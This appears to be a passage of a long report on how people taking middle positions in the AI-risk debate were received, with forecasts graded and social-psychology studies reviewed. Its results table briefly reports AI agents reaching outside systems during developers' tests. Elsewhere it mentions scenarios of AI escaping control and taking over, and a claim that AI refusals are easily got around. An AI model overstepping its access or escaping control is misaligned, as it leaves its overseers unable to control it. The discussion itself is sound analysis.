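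The best evidence on biology is more comforting but older. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on work with viruses. About 5% of those who could use AI completed the main sequence, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, which is not a significant difference. AI may have helped a little with individual steps, but the trial was too small to be sure. The result suggests that in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill still limited what amateurs could do with chatbots. Models have improved a lot since, and the trial didn't involve experts, whom AI might help more. For d/acc, the result means only that there was still time to build defences, and it doesn't show whether anyone was building them.

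### How did the critics do?

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and reported that progress on the things it could measure ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, an event predicted for two years after publication would instead happen after about three years and one month. A delay of that size gives little support to the view that superintelligence is decades away.

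How much this counts against them depends on the scenario's purpose. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be, and that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. But its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, so it is fair to judge them on the speed they predicted.

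One of the AI Futures Project's worst misses was its estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. After the estimate was published, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster. The project now says that its estimate was too high, and that programmers were getting about that much benefit only by late 2025. It would like better data, and a commenter on its blog noted that users of one Claude model had reported gains of anywhere from 30% to 700%.

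Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters in general, like the group, had expected too much, though its writer thought the miss was too small to justify much change in views. The 2025 predictions were also the easy part of *AI 2027*. Its important claims are about AI automating research and escaping control, and the self-grading provides little evidence for or against those.

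Accelerationists have mostly avoided checkable predictions. Andreessen promises abundance but gives no dates, and Verdon's claim of a thermodynamic bias could fit almost anything that happens in the next ten years. Sacks's 2025 declaration that the doomers had been wrong was a claim about the present.

The nearest substitutes for forecasts by accelerationism's leaders come from enthusiasts outside the leadership. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. Musk had also signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so his mistake is weak evidence about accelerationism. Still, accelerationists should make forecasts of their own if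 they mock other people's failed ones.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal technology:** AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | AI beat experts at changing opinions and raising small donations, but no experiment tested serious harm to the person persuaded | Undecided |
| **Normal technology:** human slowness is irrelevant in most areas | AI's lead in text persuasion disappeared when researchers slowed it down | Contradicted for text persuasion |
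| **Normal technology:** AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | The best bots and the best human teams are about level, and the bots are improving quickly | Undecided |
| **Normal technology:** economic effects will arrive slowly | Adoption by firms is steady, few companies report higher profits, and much more code has led to only somewhat more software | Supported so far |
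| **Normal technology:** AI's role in AI research will grow gradually | Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose quickly, without a sustained doubling of pace | Undecided |
| **Normal technology:** keeping control of AI isn't particularly hard | AI agents reached outside systems during developers' tests | Contradicted by current practice |
| **D/acc:** defenders can stay ahead if people help them | Attack skills are growing quickly and some defenders get early access, but nobody has measured the balance | Undecided |
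| ***AI 2027*:** the pace of progress in 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, by its writers' own grading | Contradicted on speed |
| ***AI 2027*:** AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years | The deadline hasn't passed | Undecided |
| **Accelerationists:** faster AI will bring abundance with little danger | No dated prediction from the movement's leaders to check | Undecided |

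## Were the people in between argued with or punished?

Nearly all the published replies to Buterin and to Narayanan and Kapoor are objections to their arguments. Kokotajlo asked who would build Buterin's defences, and the AI Futures Project disputed six claims in the normal technology essay. Neither questioned the motives of those they criticised. Accusations are rarer and appear mostly in comment threads and on social media. None of the three men seems to have written about losing a job, a grant or an invitation because of his views.

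They were also hard to punish. Buterin is rich, and Narayanan is a professor at Princeton. Kapoor was still a doctoral student when the essay came out, so he had more to lose, but he had a well-known co-author. A junior engineer at an AI company who said the same things might be easier to punish.

### An excuse and a donation

One of the few accusations against d/acc appeared in December 2023 on The Motte, a discussion forum, where the post *E/acc and the political compass of AI war* had welcomed Buterin's proposal. One reader objected that people connected to machines could never keep up with machines on their own unless somebody greatly slowed the machines down. The reader expected d/acc to spread anyway, because ambitious young men want to do the most valuable work they can find, and d/acc is plausible enough to give them an excuse to do that work, which is building AI.

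This charge applies more to Buterin's followers than to Buterin, and it is almost impossible to disprove, because someone who sincerely wants to build defensive AI and someone who wants an excuse may well apply for the same job. But the reader usefully concluded from it that any serious plan for a pause should include well-paid, prestigious work for the young developers it would leave idle.

Buterin has also faced a more personal criticism, over a donation to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He gave it part of his 2021 windfall in Shiba Inu coins. He expected the coin's price to collapse soon, but the institute sold its share for about $500 million, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. People online kept citing the gift to link him to the institute's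 policies. In March 2026 he replied that the money had not given him any say in those policies and did not mean he agreed with all of them, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports.

It is reasonable to ask who paid for a campaign, but Buterin's $500 million gift is a poor guide to his views, because he disagrees with much of what the institute now does. He says its original plan attracted him because it covered biological and nuclear dangers as well as AI. The institute later turned to cultural and political campaigning, citing the approach of AGI and the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. Buterin fears that such well-funded campaigns can lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile".

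Buterin gave the example of rules that make AI models or DNA-synthesis equipment refuse dangerous requests. He thinks people can easily get around such rules, and that governments might then ban open models or let one approved company take over. He still praised the institute's declaration on "pro-human" AI, welcomed its research on how AI could concentrate power and wished it well, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy*.

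### What the attention brought

Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly cheerful about how their essay was received. In their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they call the essay the most influential thing either had done. Three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed it in a single month, one co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* also covered it. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after the essay and began turning it into a book, planned for 2027.

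They also heard from people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, who already thought along similar lines but had come to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay reassured them. Readers like these rarely post about AI risk, so someone who followed only the quarrel with the AI Futures Project would have missed much of the essay's audience.

Buterin's essay also brought him a wider audience. In 2023, Fortune took it as a sign that his influence had spread well beyond cryptocurrency.

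Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about their critics are mild. In their guide, they say that people seem "clueless" when readers take their statements without the premises, and they felt Alexander had read their prediction about forecasting this way. But they can also be sharp. In the same guide, they call most commentary on how fast AI is spreading "simply unserious", which criticizes the commentators as well as their numbers.

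Narayanan and Kapoor have also debated their opponents repeatedly. Besides debating Lifland, Kapoor has debated Kokotajlo, as has Narayanan. Narayanan also debated Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, about whether that progress has a speed limit. Their debate appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Narayanan and Kapoor like conversations that participants can edit before publication, because people are then more willing to ask stupid questions.

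### The article they wrote together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop on the future of AI. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, one of *AI 2027*'s writers, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. They tried to find something about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't.

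Carlini talked to the others at later events and wrote a first draft. The two sides then revised it several times until both were satisfied that it represented their views. On 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which set out eleven points of agreement.

The first two points depend on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all.

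Each side accepts the other's conclusion only under a condition, but the second point still commits Narayanan and Kapoor to something definite. If strong AGI arrives within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Their guide had declined to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, but readers now know what would count against their view by 2035.

All five *AI 2027* writers admitted that they thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look much the same at the start of that year as it did in 2025. Since April, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. The scenario was therefore faster than any of these three expected, though they still considered it plausible.

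| Subject | What all five accept | What the *AI 2027* writers believe | What Narayanan and Kapoor believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong AGI** | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | It can't come from the laboratory alone, because it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| **Benchmarks** | AI could beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Some tests are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job, and people will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
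| **Everyday tasks** | In late 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | Developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years | Fixing them will take much longer |
| **Control** | Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls will help to manage AI's effects |
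| **AI that improves AI** | Doing this in secret would be dangerous | It could bring very rapid gains | Obstacles such as a lack of real-world data could hold it back |

Their forecast about benchmarks soon looked cautious. It even covered ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve but AI at the time could not. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that used features OpenAI had designed.

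All five also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a forecast that may already be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Whether this counts as independent discovery depends partly on how much people did to choose the problems and guide the model. If it does count, both sides underestimated the technology.

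The five want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to examine systems during and after training. They would also strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give outside researchers legal protection for testing AI. They say governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that nobody should let today's AI control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on its own.

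They agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks and other threats. This is close to Buterin's view, although he took no part in the article.

*AI 2027* warns of greater danger from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it is more open to letting AI make important decisions. It says handing over some decisions might make sense once people have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI, and deciding how to use it, to remain human work.

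In their eleven points, Kapoor and colleagues leave out most of the policies that the two sides would fight over, including licences for powerful models, limits on models that anyone can download, and an international halt. The two sides do agree, but most easily on measures that would do little harm if their own forecasts proved wrong. A company that publishes a safety report for a harmless model wastes a little effort, whereas a government that bans a harmless model does much more damage.

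Early readers liked the article. One who commented at Asterisk was glad that it made it harder for people to use disagreement among experts as a reason to abandon all caution. Another called it admirable but questioned both sides. This reader asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor really thought AI would need 10,000 examples, rather than ten, to learn to book a complicated trip. The reader also asked how *AI 2027* would account for a case in which AI could do 60 to 70% of AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas.

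This reader also asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The five said they were still working together on measurements that could distinguish between their two futures.

### When the person in between runs an AI company

Anthropic also stands between the camps, since it warns that AI could be catastrophic and builds some of the most capable systems in the world. In October 2025 David Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was replying to the essay in which Clark compared AI to a creature in a dark bedroom. He thought Anthropic was frightening people into passing state laws that would hurt start-ups. According to Roytburg, Sacks widened the accusation a month later, alleging a $1 billion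 campaign to turn the public against AI.

An accusation of self-interest is more plausible against Anthropic than against Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. They may sell more books if people agree with them, but Anthropic could gain billions of dollars from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The charge can still be tested by looking at which rules the company supports. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, pointed out that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals far more than a start-up. This is good evidence against the specific claim about start-ups, though the company could still profit from a reputation for caution.

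Anthropic drew criticism from the other direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The objection is that the policy lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change was more evidence that society isn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He was criticizing the situation at least as much as Anthropic's sincerity.

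The company also faced something close to a sanction that month, although not from either camp. After it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. The dispute was over the terms of military use, not Anthropic's forecasts. But the most severe punishments usually come from people who can cancel contracts, and few of them take part in online debates about AI.

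On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

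Others rejected the idea. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The endorsements are less surprising than they look because letting in evaluators restricts a company much less than slowing down does, and Altman's only specific promise was to let them in. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would also protect their lead over everyone else. Sacks's suspicion could therefore apply to all of them, so it makes sense to judge each proposal by whom it would restrict.

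### AI optimism

Nora Belrose, then at the open-source research group EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, started a smaller movement called AI optimism in late 2023. They argued that recent AI had proved much easier to control than many people feared, because neural networks pick up human common sense and developers can shape their behaviour with simple methods. They thought the important question was who would control it. They supported open-source AI and opposed leaving research to a few corporations in the name of safety.

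Their views on power are therefore close to Buterin's, but they see much less danger from AI. In their essay "AI is easy to control", they estimated the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, while Buterin put the chance of a similarly bad outcome at about 10%. They still thought a 1% risk was worth considering, unlike accelerationists who regard the whole subject as a campaign against technology.

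Their essay argued that people could probably keep control of AI and that, even if they lost it, an AI with good values would do no harm. One critic replied that this misdescribed the worry, because hardly anyone fears an AI with good values; people fear capable systems with bad ones. The case for optimism therefore has to rest on showing that training reliably produces good values. This is a useful objection because it identifies the claim about values as the part of the argument that matters.

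AI optimism may have received this kind of answer because its founders argued in their opponents' terms. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war* contrasts them with outsiders who had attacked the fear of AI doom without studying the literature behind it. Its writer thought only people willing to engage closely with that literature could change the minds of educated doomers. The writer was an admirer who had been promoting Pope's essays for almost a year, so this explanation is not independent.

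### Who insulted whom?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, explicitly took a middle position in his March 2026 essay *2023*, explaining why he was not a doomer and why he was "not an anti-doomer, either". He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. But he argues that intelligence is different from knowledge, and that gaining knowledge often takes experiments, money and time.

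He asks the reader to imagine a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He says no intelligence could work out exactly where every river will run in fifty years without waiting just as long to see. He thinks an AI trying to conquer the world would keep meeting such problems, as well as secrets it couldn't deduce and systems that people were watching over. He therefore opposes a ban on AI development. But he accepts that criminals and others could use AI to cause catastrophes, and he criticises the "anti-doom" crowd for dismissing almost any risk that sounds exotic, especially if it would make developers responsible for something.

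On 26 March Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, answered on LessWrong in *What if superintelligence is just weak?* (2026). His main objection was that an AI only has to be better than people to defeat humanity, not all-powerful. He compared people to the owner of a tiger cub, who should think about how big it will be in a year. One reader of Ball's essay made a similar point about *AI 2027*, where the AI takes over through politics, factories and biological weapons and never needs to predict the course of a river. This is a strong reply, because Ball's example shows that some things are impossible to predict, but human conquerors have succeeded without predicting them.

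The argument about manners was almost as long. Lermen had called one section of his post "An Old Argument, Made Worse" and accused Ball of corrupting a position that the economist Robin Hanson had held in 2008. A reader who agreed with Lermen on the substance asked him to be more respectful, saying that Ball argued in good faith and had changed his mind about several things. Lermen answered by quoting Ball's sneer at "the tautological pattern of the AI safetyist mind".

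Another participant sided with Lermen, saying that Ball insulted people, including this participant, more often than almost anyone else the community respects. The first reader replied that an ineffective tactic doesn't become effective because someone else uses it. Lermen disliked the idea that others could mock him but he couldn't mock them back. Still, he said he would think about softening the piece, and what appears to be a later copy no longer contains the section about Hanson. He also corrected his comment that Ball "totally rules out" human extinction by AI, which Ball had called "highly unlikely".

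So the mockery ran in both directions, and people on Lermen's own side persuaded him to withdraw some of his. The quarrel was also small. Lermen's LessWrong profile lists 30 points and 25 comments for the post. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, another reply to Ball's essay, called Ball one of the more thoughtful people in AI policy before arguing that he was badly wrong about superintelligence. Lermen could have been as respectful without dropping any of his arguments.

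Ball does describe a difficult period, but it came from a different dispute, in which he publicly opposed some of the government's recent actions against the AI industry. He calls this a tough decision and gives the stress of the previous month as one reason he had stopped writing for a few weeks.

### Does a letter show mass support?

The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 letter by employees that shares its main phrase with Amodei's essay, are poor evidence of where people stand between the camps or of mass support for a middle position. People who agree on very little else can sign a call for a slower pace, whether they want to stop AI completely and see it as a first step or expect AI to go well but think a rushed release might cause an accident.

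The number of people who could have signed also matters. If 1,000 employees sign a letter at companies with 20,000 staff, 95% have not signed. Some of those people disagree, some fear for their jobs and others have never seen the letter, but the signature count alone doesn't show how many are in each group.

The AI Impacts survey from December 2024 is a better guide, because it let researchers choose among several speeds. A moderate slowdown already had considerable support, though well short of a majority. But the survey probably missed many researchers at the leading AI companies, so a letter signed by many of their employees would add evidence that people whose income depends on AI are willing to sign a demand about its pace.

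A middle position also involves more than wanting a slower pace. Buterin wants more time to build defences, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of development matters less than how people deploy AI. A petition about pace could attract Buterin's followers but not interest Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### What nobody writes down

Most of the evidence about how people treat those in between comes from essays, posts and interviews. Disagreement is overrepresented in these sources, because a reader who agrees with Buterin may feel less need to write a response than one who disagrees. This makes the reception look more hostile than it was.

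Unrecorded punishments distort the record in the other direction. Suppose twenty conference organisers consider inviting a researcher with moderate views. Twelve invite her, five choose someone else for ordinary reasons, and three reject her because they think she would annoy their donors. The twelve invitations appear in published programmes, but there is no record of the three refusals, and the researcher may never learn of them.

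These two errors pull in opposite directions and might roughly cancel out, but nobody has measured either. To measure them, researchers could interview a random sample of people at AI companies, universities and safety organisations, promise them anonymity and ask whether they had ever lost work, money or friends over their views on AI. Counting hostile posts would help much less. The interviewers would have to ask doomers and accelerationists the same questions as moderates. Otherwise, they could find that many moderates had suffered for their opinions without discovering that the other two groups had suffered just as much.

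## Why would divided groups turn on people between them?

Psychologists and sociologists have spent about forty years studying how groups in conflict judge reporters, disloyal members, close neighbours and people who won't take a side. In their experiments, volunteers watched news clips, read short stories or played games for small sums of money, and the topics were war, race, diet and American politics. Applying the results to AI is guesswork, but it suggests what to look for in how people responded to Buterin and to Narayanan and Kapoor.

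### One broadcast, two complaints

In September 1982 Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued bitterly over how much Israel was to blame. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports an experiment in which 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7.

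The two groups also remembered the programmes differently. Pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel had been favourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figure at 16%. Each group also expected the broadcasts to turn undecided viewers against its own side.

Faulty memory can't explain the whole effect. When the researchers adjusted for what the students thought the programmes had contained, the two groups still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. Ross later explained to the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think that someone who calls it grey is biased. Each is comparing the report with what they believe to be true, so neither has to misread it to find it biased.

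Vallone and colleagues also found limits to the effect. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, 66% thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed specific articles to supporters of both candidates, who did not generally see hostile bias in them. This may be because the contest was over and few of them had strong feelings about the candidates. In the Beirut experiment, the partisans who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias. Other researchers have since found the effect in many countries and disputes.

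If the same thing happens with AI, committed and well-informed people in both camps should think a middle position favours their opponents, while the many researchers in neither camp should be much less bothered by it. Accelerationists would notice Buterin's pages on extinction, and doom-leaning readers would notice his pages on tyranny. "AI as Normal Technology" would look like a case for regulation to accelerationists and a case for complacency to doom-leaning readers. Some of Buterin's early readers instead took his essay as support for what they already believed.

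The prediction is also weaker for essayists than for reporters. According to the Washington Post, people usually complain less about obviously biased sources than about reports that explore both sides. Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor openly argue for their views, so a journalist who covers the dispute evenly may face more accusations of bias than they do.

### Disloyal members and close neighbours

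In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked Belgians to rate a person who was either Belgian or North African, and either likeable, neutral or unlikeable. The participants rated the unlikeable Belgian lower than the equally unlikeable North African. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect. The participants also rated the likeable Belgian higher than the likeable North African. A follow-up experiment found the effect only for qualities that helped define the group.

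One explanation is that a bad member embarrasses the rest of the group. Lewis and Sherman suggest that people sometimes judge such a member harshly to protect the group's good name, and with it their own. In the experiment reported in *Black sheep and expectancy violation*, white participants played a team game with a white or Black partner. They again judged partners of their own race more extremely, but the difference was reliable only when the partner had played badly. It was clearest among participants who identified strongly with their group.

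This research is about group members, so its prediction depends on who counts as a member. Narayanan and Kapoor never belonged to the doom-leaning camp or to e/acc, so neither camp has a special reason to treat them as traitors. Buterin had sympathised with e/acc and given a fortune to an AI safety nonprofit, so either camp could have regarded him as a deserter. But if a camp saw him as a likeable member, the same research predicts extra warmth towards him. The black sheep effect is therefore a poor explanation of either a hostile or a friendly reception, because it could fit both after the fact.

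Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. They could give accelerationists an essay that favours slowing AI, telling half of them that a prominent e/acc supporter wrote it and the other half that an economist did. If the e/acc supporter got worse ratings for the same essay, the most likely reason would be concern about loyalty.

Groups can also be hard on outsiders who resemble them. In 1999, Judith White and Ellen Langer described this as horizontal hostility, in which members of a minority view a similar but more mainstream group relatively unfavorably. The more mainstream group doesn't return the hostility to the same degree. White, Schmitt and Langer, in *Horizontal Hostility*, found the same pattern among members of minority political parties in Greece. They also found that when they drew attention to the meat-eating majority, vegetarians became more positive about vegans,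 but vegans became more negative about vegetarians.

In a related experiment that White described to Harvard Magazine, gay men and lesbians rated an artist's portfolio. They gave it an average score of 5.9 when the artist was gay or lesbian, 5.2 when bisexual and 5.0 when heterosexual. The bisexual artist scored only slightly higher than the heterosexual one, despite having more in common with the judges.

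A later comparison of four groups who don't eat meat, *Data from: Horizontal hostility among non-meat eaters* (2015), gave mixed results. People who were vegetarian for ethical reasons rated people who were vegetarian for their health lower than they rated vegans, as the theory predicts. But when nothing drew attention to meat-eaters, vegans preferred the ethical vegetarians to the health vegetarians, which the researcher hadn't expected.

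For d/acc, horizontal hostility predicts that people who want AI stopped will be less friendly towards Buterin than he is towards them. He agrees with most of their argument about the danger but recommends something that governments and engineers find much easier to accept. Because he also called d/acc a "subspecies" of e/acc, the most committed accelerationists might resent him in the same way. The effect should be strongest when a politician or a large audience is listening, because being mistaken for a more moderate group matters most then.

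Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology thesis is closer to the views of the AI industry's fiercer critics than to those of either camp. Watters's rejection of the word "normal" and Ohm's complaint that the pair's recent essays are tamer than their book could therefore reflect rivalry between people with similar views. But both critics gave reasons that would make sense without any rivalry.

### People who won't take a side

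Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, ran eleven experiments with 4,383 people, mostly online. In one, 401 participants read about a businessman thinking of running for office. A reporter asked him whether American football players should be free to kneel during the national anthem. He either openly disagreed with his audience or said he couldn't take a side.

Participants who shared the audience's opinion trusted him less when he took no side than when he contradicted them, even though his silence spared them an open disagreement. They rated his trustworthiness 3.25 on a seven-point scale when he took no side and 5.01 when he disagreed. They seem to have assumed that he was hiding something. In several of the experiments, people thought that someone who gave no opinion was conservative if the audience was liberal, and vice versa.

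This distrust also affected decisions about money. When 402 people chose a partner for a game with cash prizes, 61% preferred a stranger who disagreed with them about gun ownership to one who had declined to give an opinion. But in a similar game where participants couldn't choose their partner, 73% cooperated with an opponent and 71% with someone who took no side, a difference small enough to be chance.

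Silver and Shaw found that the distrust nearly disappeared when people believed the neutrality was real. A politician who said she couldn't take a side on border security scored 3.04 for trust. Participants who also read that she had privately told her husband she'd always been neutral gave her 5.02. That was about the same as the 5.21 she got for openly opposing the participants' view, and more people were willing to vote for her.

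Few people can prove their sincerity with a private conversation, but giving a reason for not taking a side helps. A new acquaintance who refused to take a side on gun control scored 4.46, compared with 4.97 for one who added that both sides had good arguments and 5.29 for an open opponent. In a follow-up study, 495 people imagined needing the trust of colleagues whose politics they didn't share, and 63% said they would stay out of it if the subject came up.

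More recent research is less encouraging for neutral people. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, describes eleven North American studies led by Gabrielle Adams and others. Participants doubted people's claims to be neutral on controversial issues, and judged those people about as immoral as people who held the opposing view. Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral* describes similar findings by Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles from more than a dozen experiments with thousands of people. The two sets of experiments may overlap, so they may not be independent evidence.

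Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly state their views openly and explain them in very long essays, so these findings suggest that people would trust them about as much as they trust open opponents. But they avoid some questions, such as the pace of AI in Buterin's 2023 essay and the world of 2035 or 2045 in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. Whatever Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, a suspicious reader could decide that they privately expect more change than they admit. In that case, they could gain some trust by answering, even if most of their readers disliked the answer.

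### How extremists can help

Extremists can also make the middle position more attractive to onlookers, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. They can have the opposite effect if onlookers judge everyone in a movement by its worst members.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations outside factory farms. The second group's description stayed the same, while the first group had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or radical tactics, such as throwing animals' blood over streets and delivery trucks.

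When the first group had used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group was 5.25, compared with 5.01 when it hadn't. A second experiment, about the climate movement, found a similar effect. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time. The first group's aims made no clear difference to support for the moderates. Support for the first group itself fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics.

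The researchers say their method may have favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. This invites a comparison people might not make if they heard about the groups weeks apart. But there is some evidence from real protests. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after suggested that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation.

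In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two further experiments, with 485 and 455 people. In one, about a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, radical protesters increased support for the moderates. In the other, about fracking in the United States, they reduced support for themselves without increasing it for the moderates. Three experiments in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that radical tactics can also damage the cause that both groups share. A moderate group might therefore gain supporters even as support for its goals falls.

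These results predict that radical arguments about AI would, on their own, have very little effect on support for moderates. A book that calls for a worldwide halt is radical in its aims, and in the experiments radical aims had almost no effect. If protesters smashed equipment in a data centre, onlookers might find Buterin's air filters and vaccines more appealing by comparison, but only if they saw him as part of the same movement. Most people probably wouldn't connect Narayanan and Kapoor with such a protest, since the two reject its main premise. The experiments had radicals on only one side, so it isn't clear what happens to a position with extremists on both.

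### Do we need psychology at all?

A simpler explanation is that anyone who disagrees with two groups gives both of them something to dispute. Suppose one camp answers yes to four questions and the other answers no to all four. Of the 16 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, 14 contradict each camp on at least one question. Criticism from both sides is therefore normal for anyone who doesn't adopt one camp's full set of views, even if every critic is calm, honest and well informed.

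This explains a lot of what happened to both middle positions. Kokotajlo asks who would build Buterin's defences because he and Buterin disagree about that, and Alexander disputes the pace of change because he expects it to be much faster. It even partly explains Ross's remark about black, white and grey. A person who sincerely believes the world is black should think "grey" is wrong, although thinking that whoever says it is biased takes a further step.

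Group psychology is worth adding as an explanation only where disagreement can't account for the response. One sign would be a camp treating one of its own members worse than an outsider who makes the same argument. Another would be critics repeatedly misremembering a text as friendlier to their opponents than it is, as the Stanford students did with the broadcasts. A third would be people attacking a moderate more fiercely than the opposite camp, even though they disagree more with the opposite camp.

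People don't always respond to arguments they disagree with. Accelerationists had plenty to dispute in "AI as Normal Technology" but mostly ignored it. People also need a reason to write a reply, and an essay that annoys their main opponents may not give them one.

### "Both sides attack me, so I must be right"

People in the middle often take comfort from being attacked by both sides. The attacks are evidence for their view only if sound positions draw such attacks more often than unsound ones do.

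Suppose there are 200 positions, 100 of them sound and 100 unsound, and both sides attack 80 of the sound ones and 70 of the unsound ones. Of the 150 positions that both sides attack, 80 are sound, so knowing only that both sides attack a position raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to about 53%. The result depends heavily on these rates, which are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

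| Sound positions attacked from both sides | Unsound positions attacked from both sides | Chance that an attacked position is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |

The bottom row is quite possible. Both sides can spot an obvious mistake, so a confused proposal may attract more critics than a careful one. To justify the top row, someone would have to explain why both sides leave most bad ideas alone.

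If both camps are wrong, the truth must contradict both, as a defender of the inference might point out. But most wrong positions also contradict both. In the example with four questions, all 14 mixed sets of answers contradict both camps, and at least 13 of them contain a mistake.

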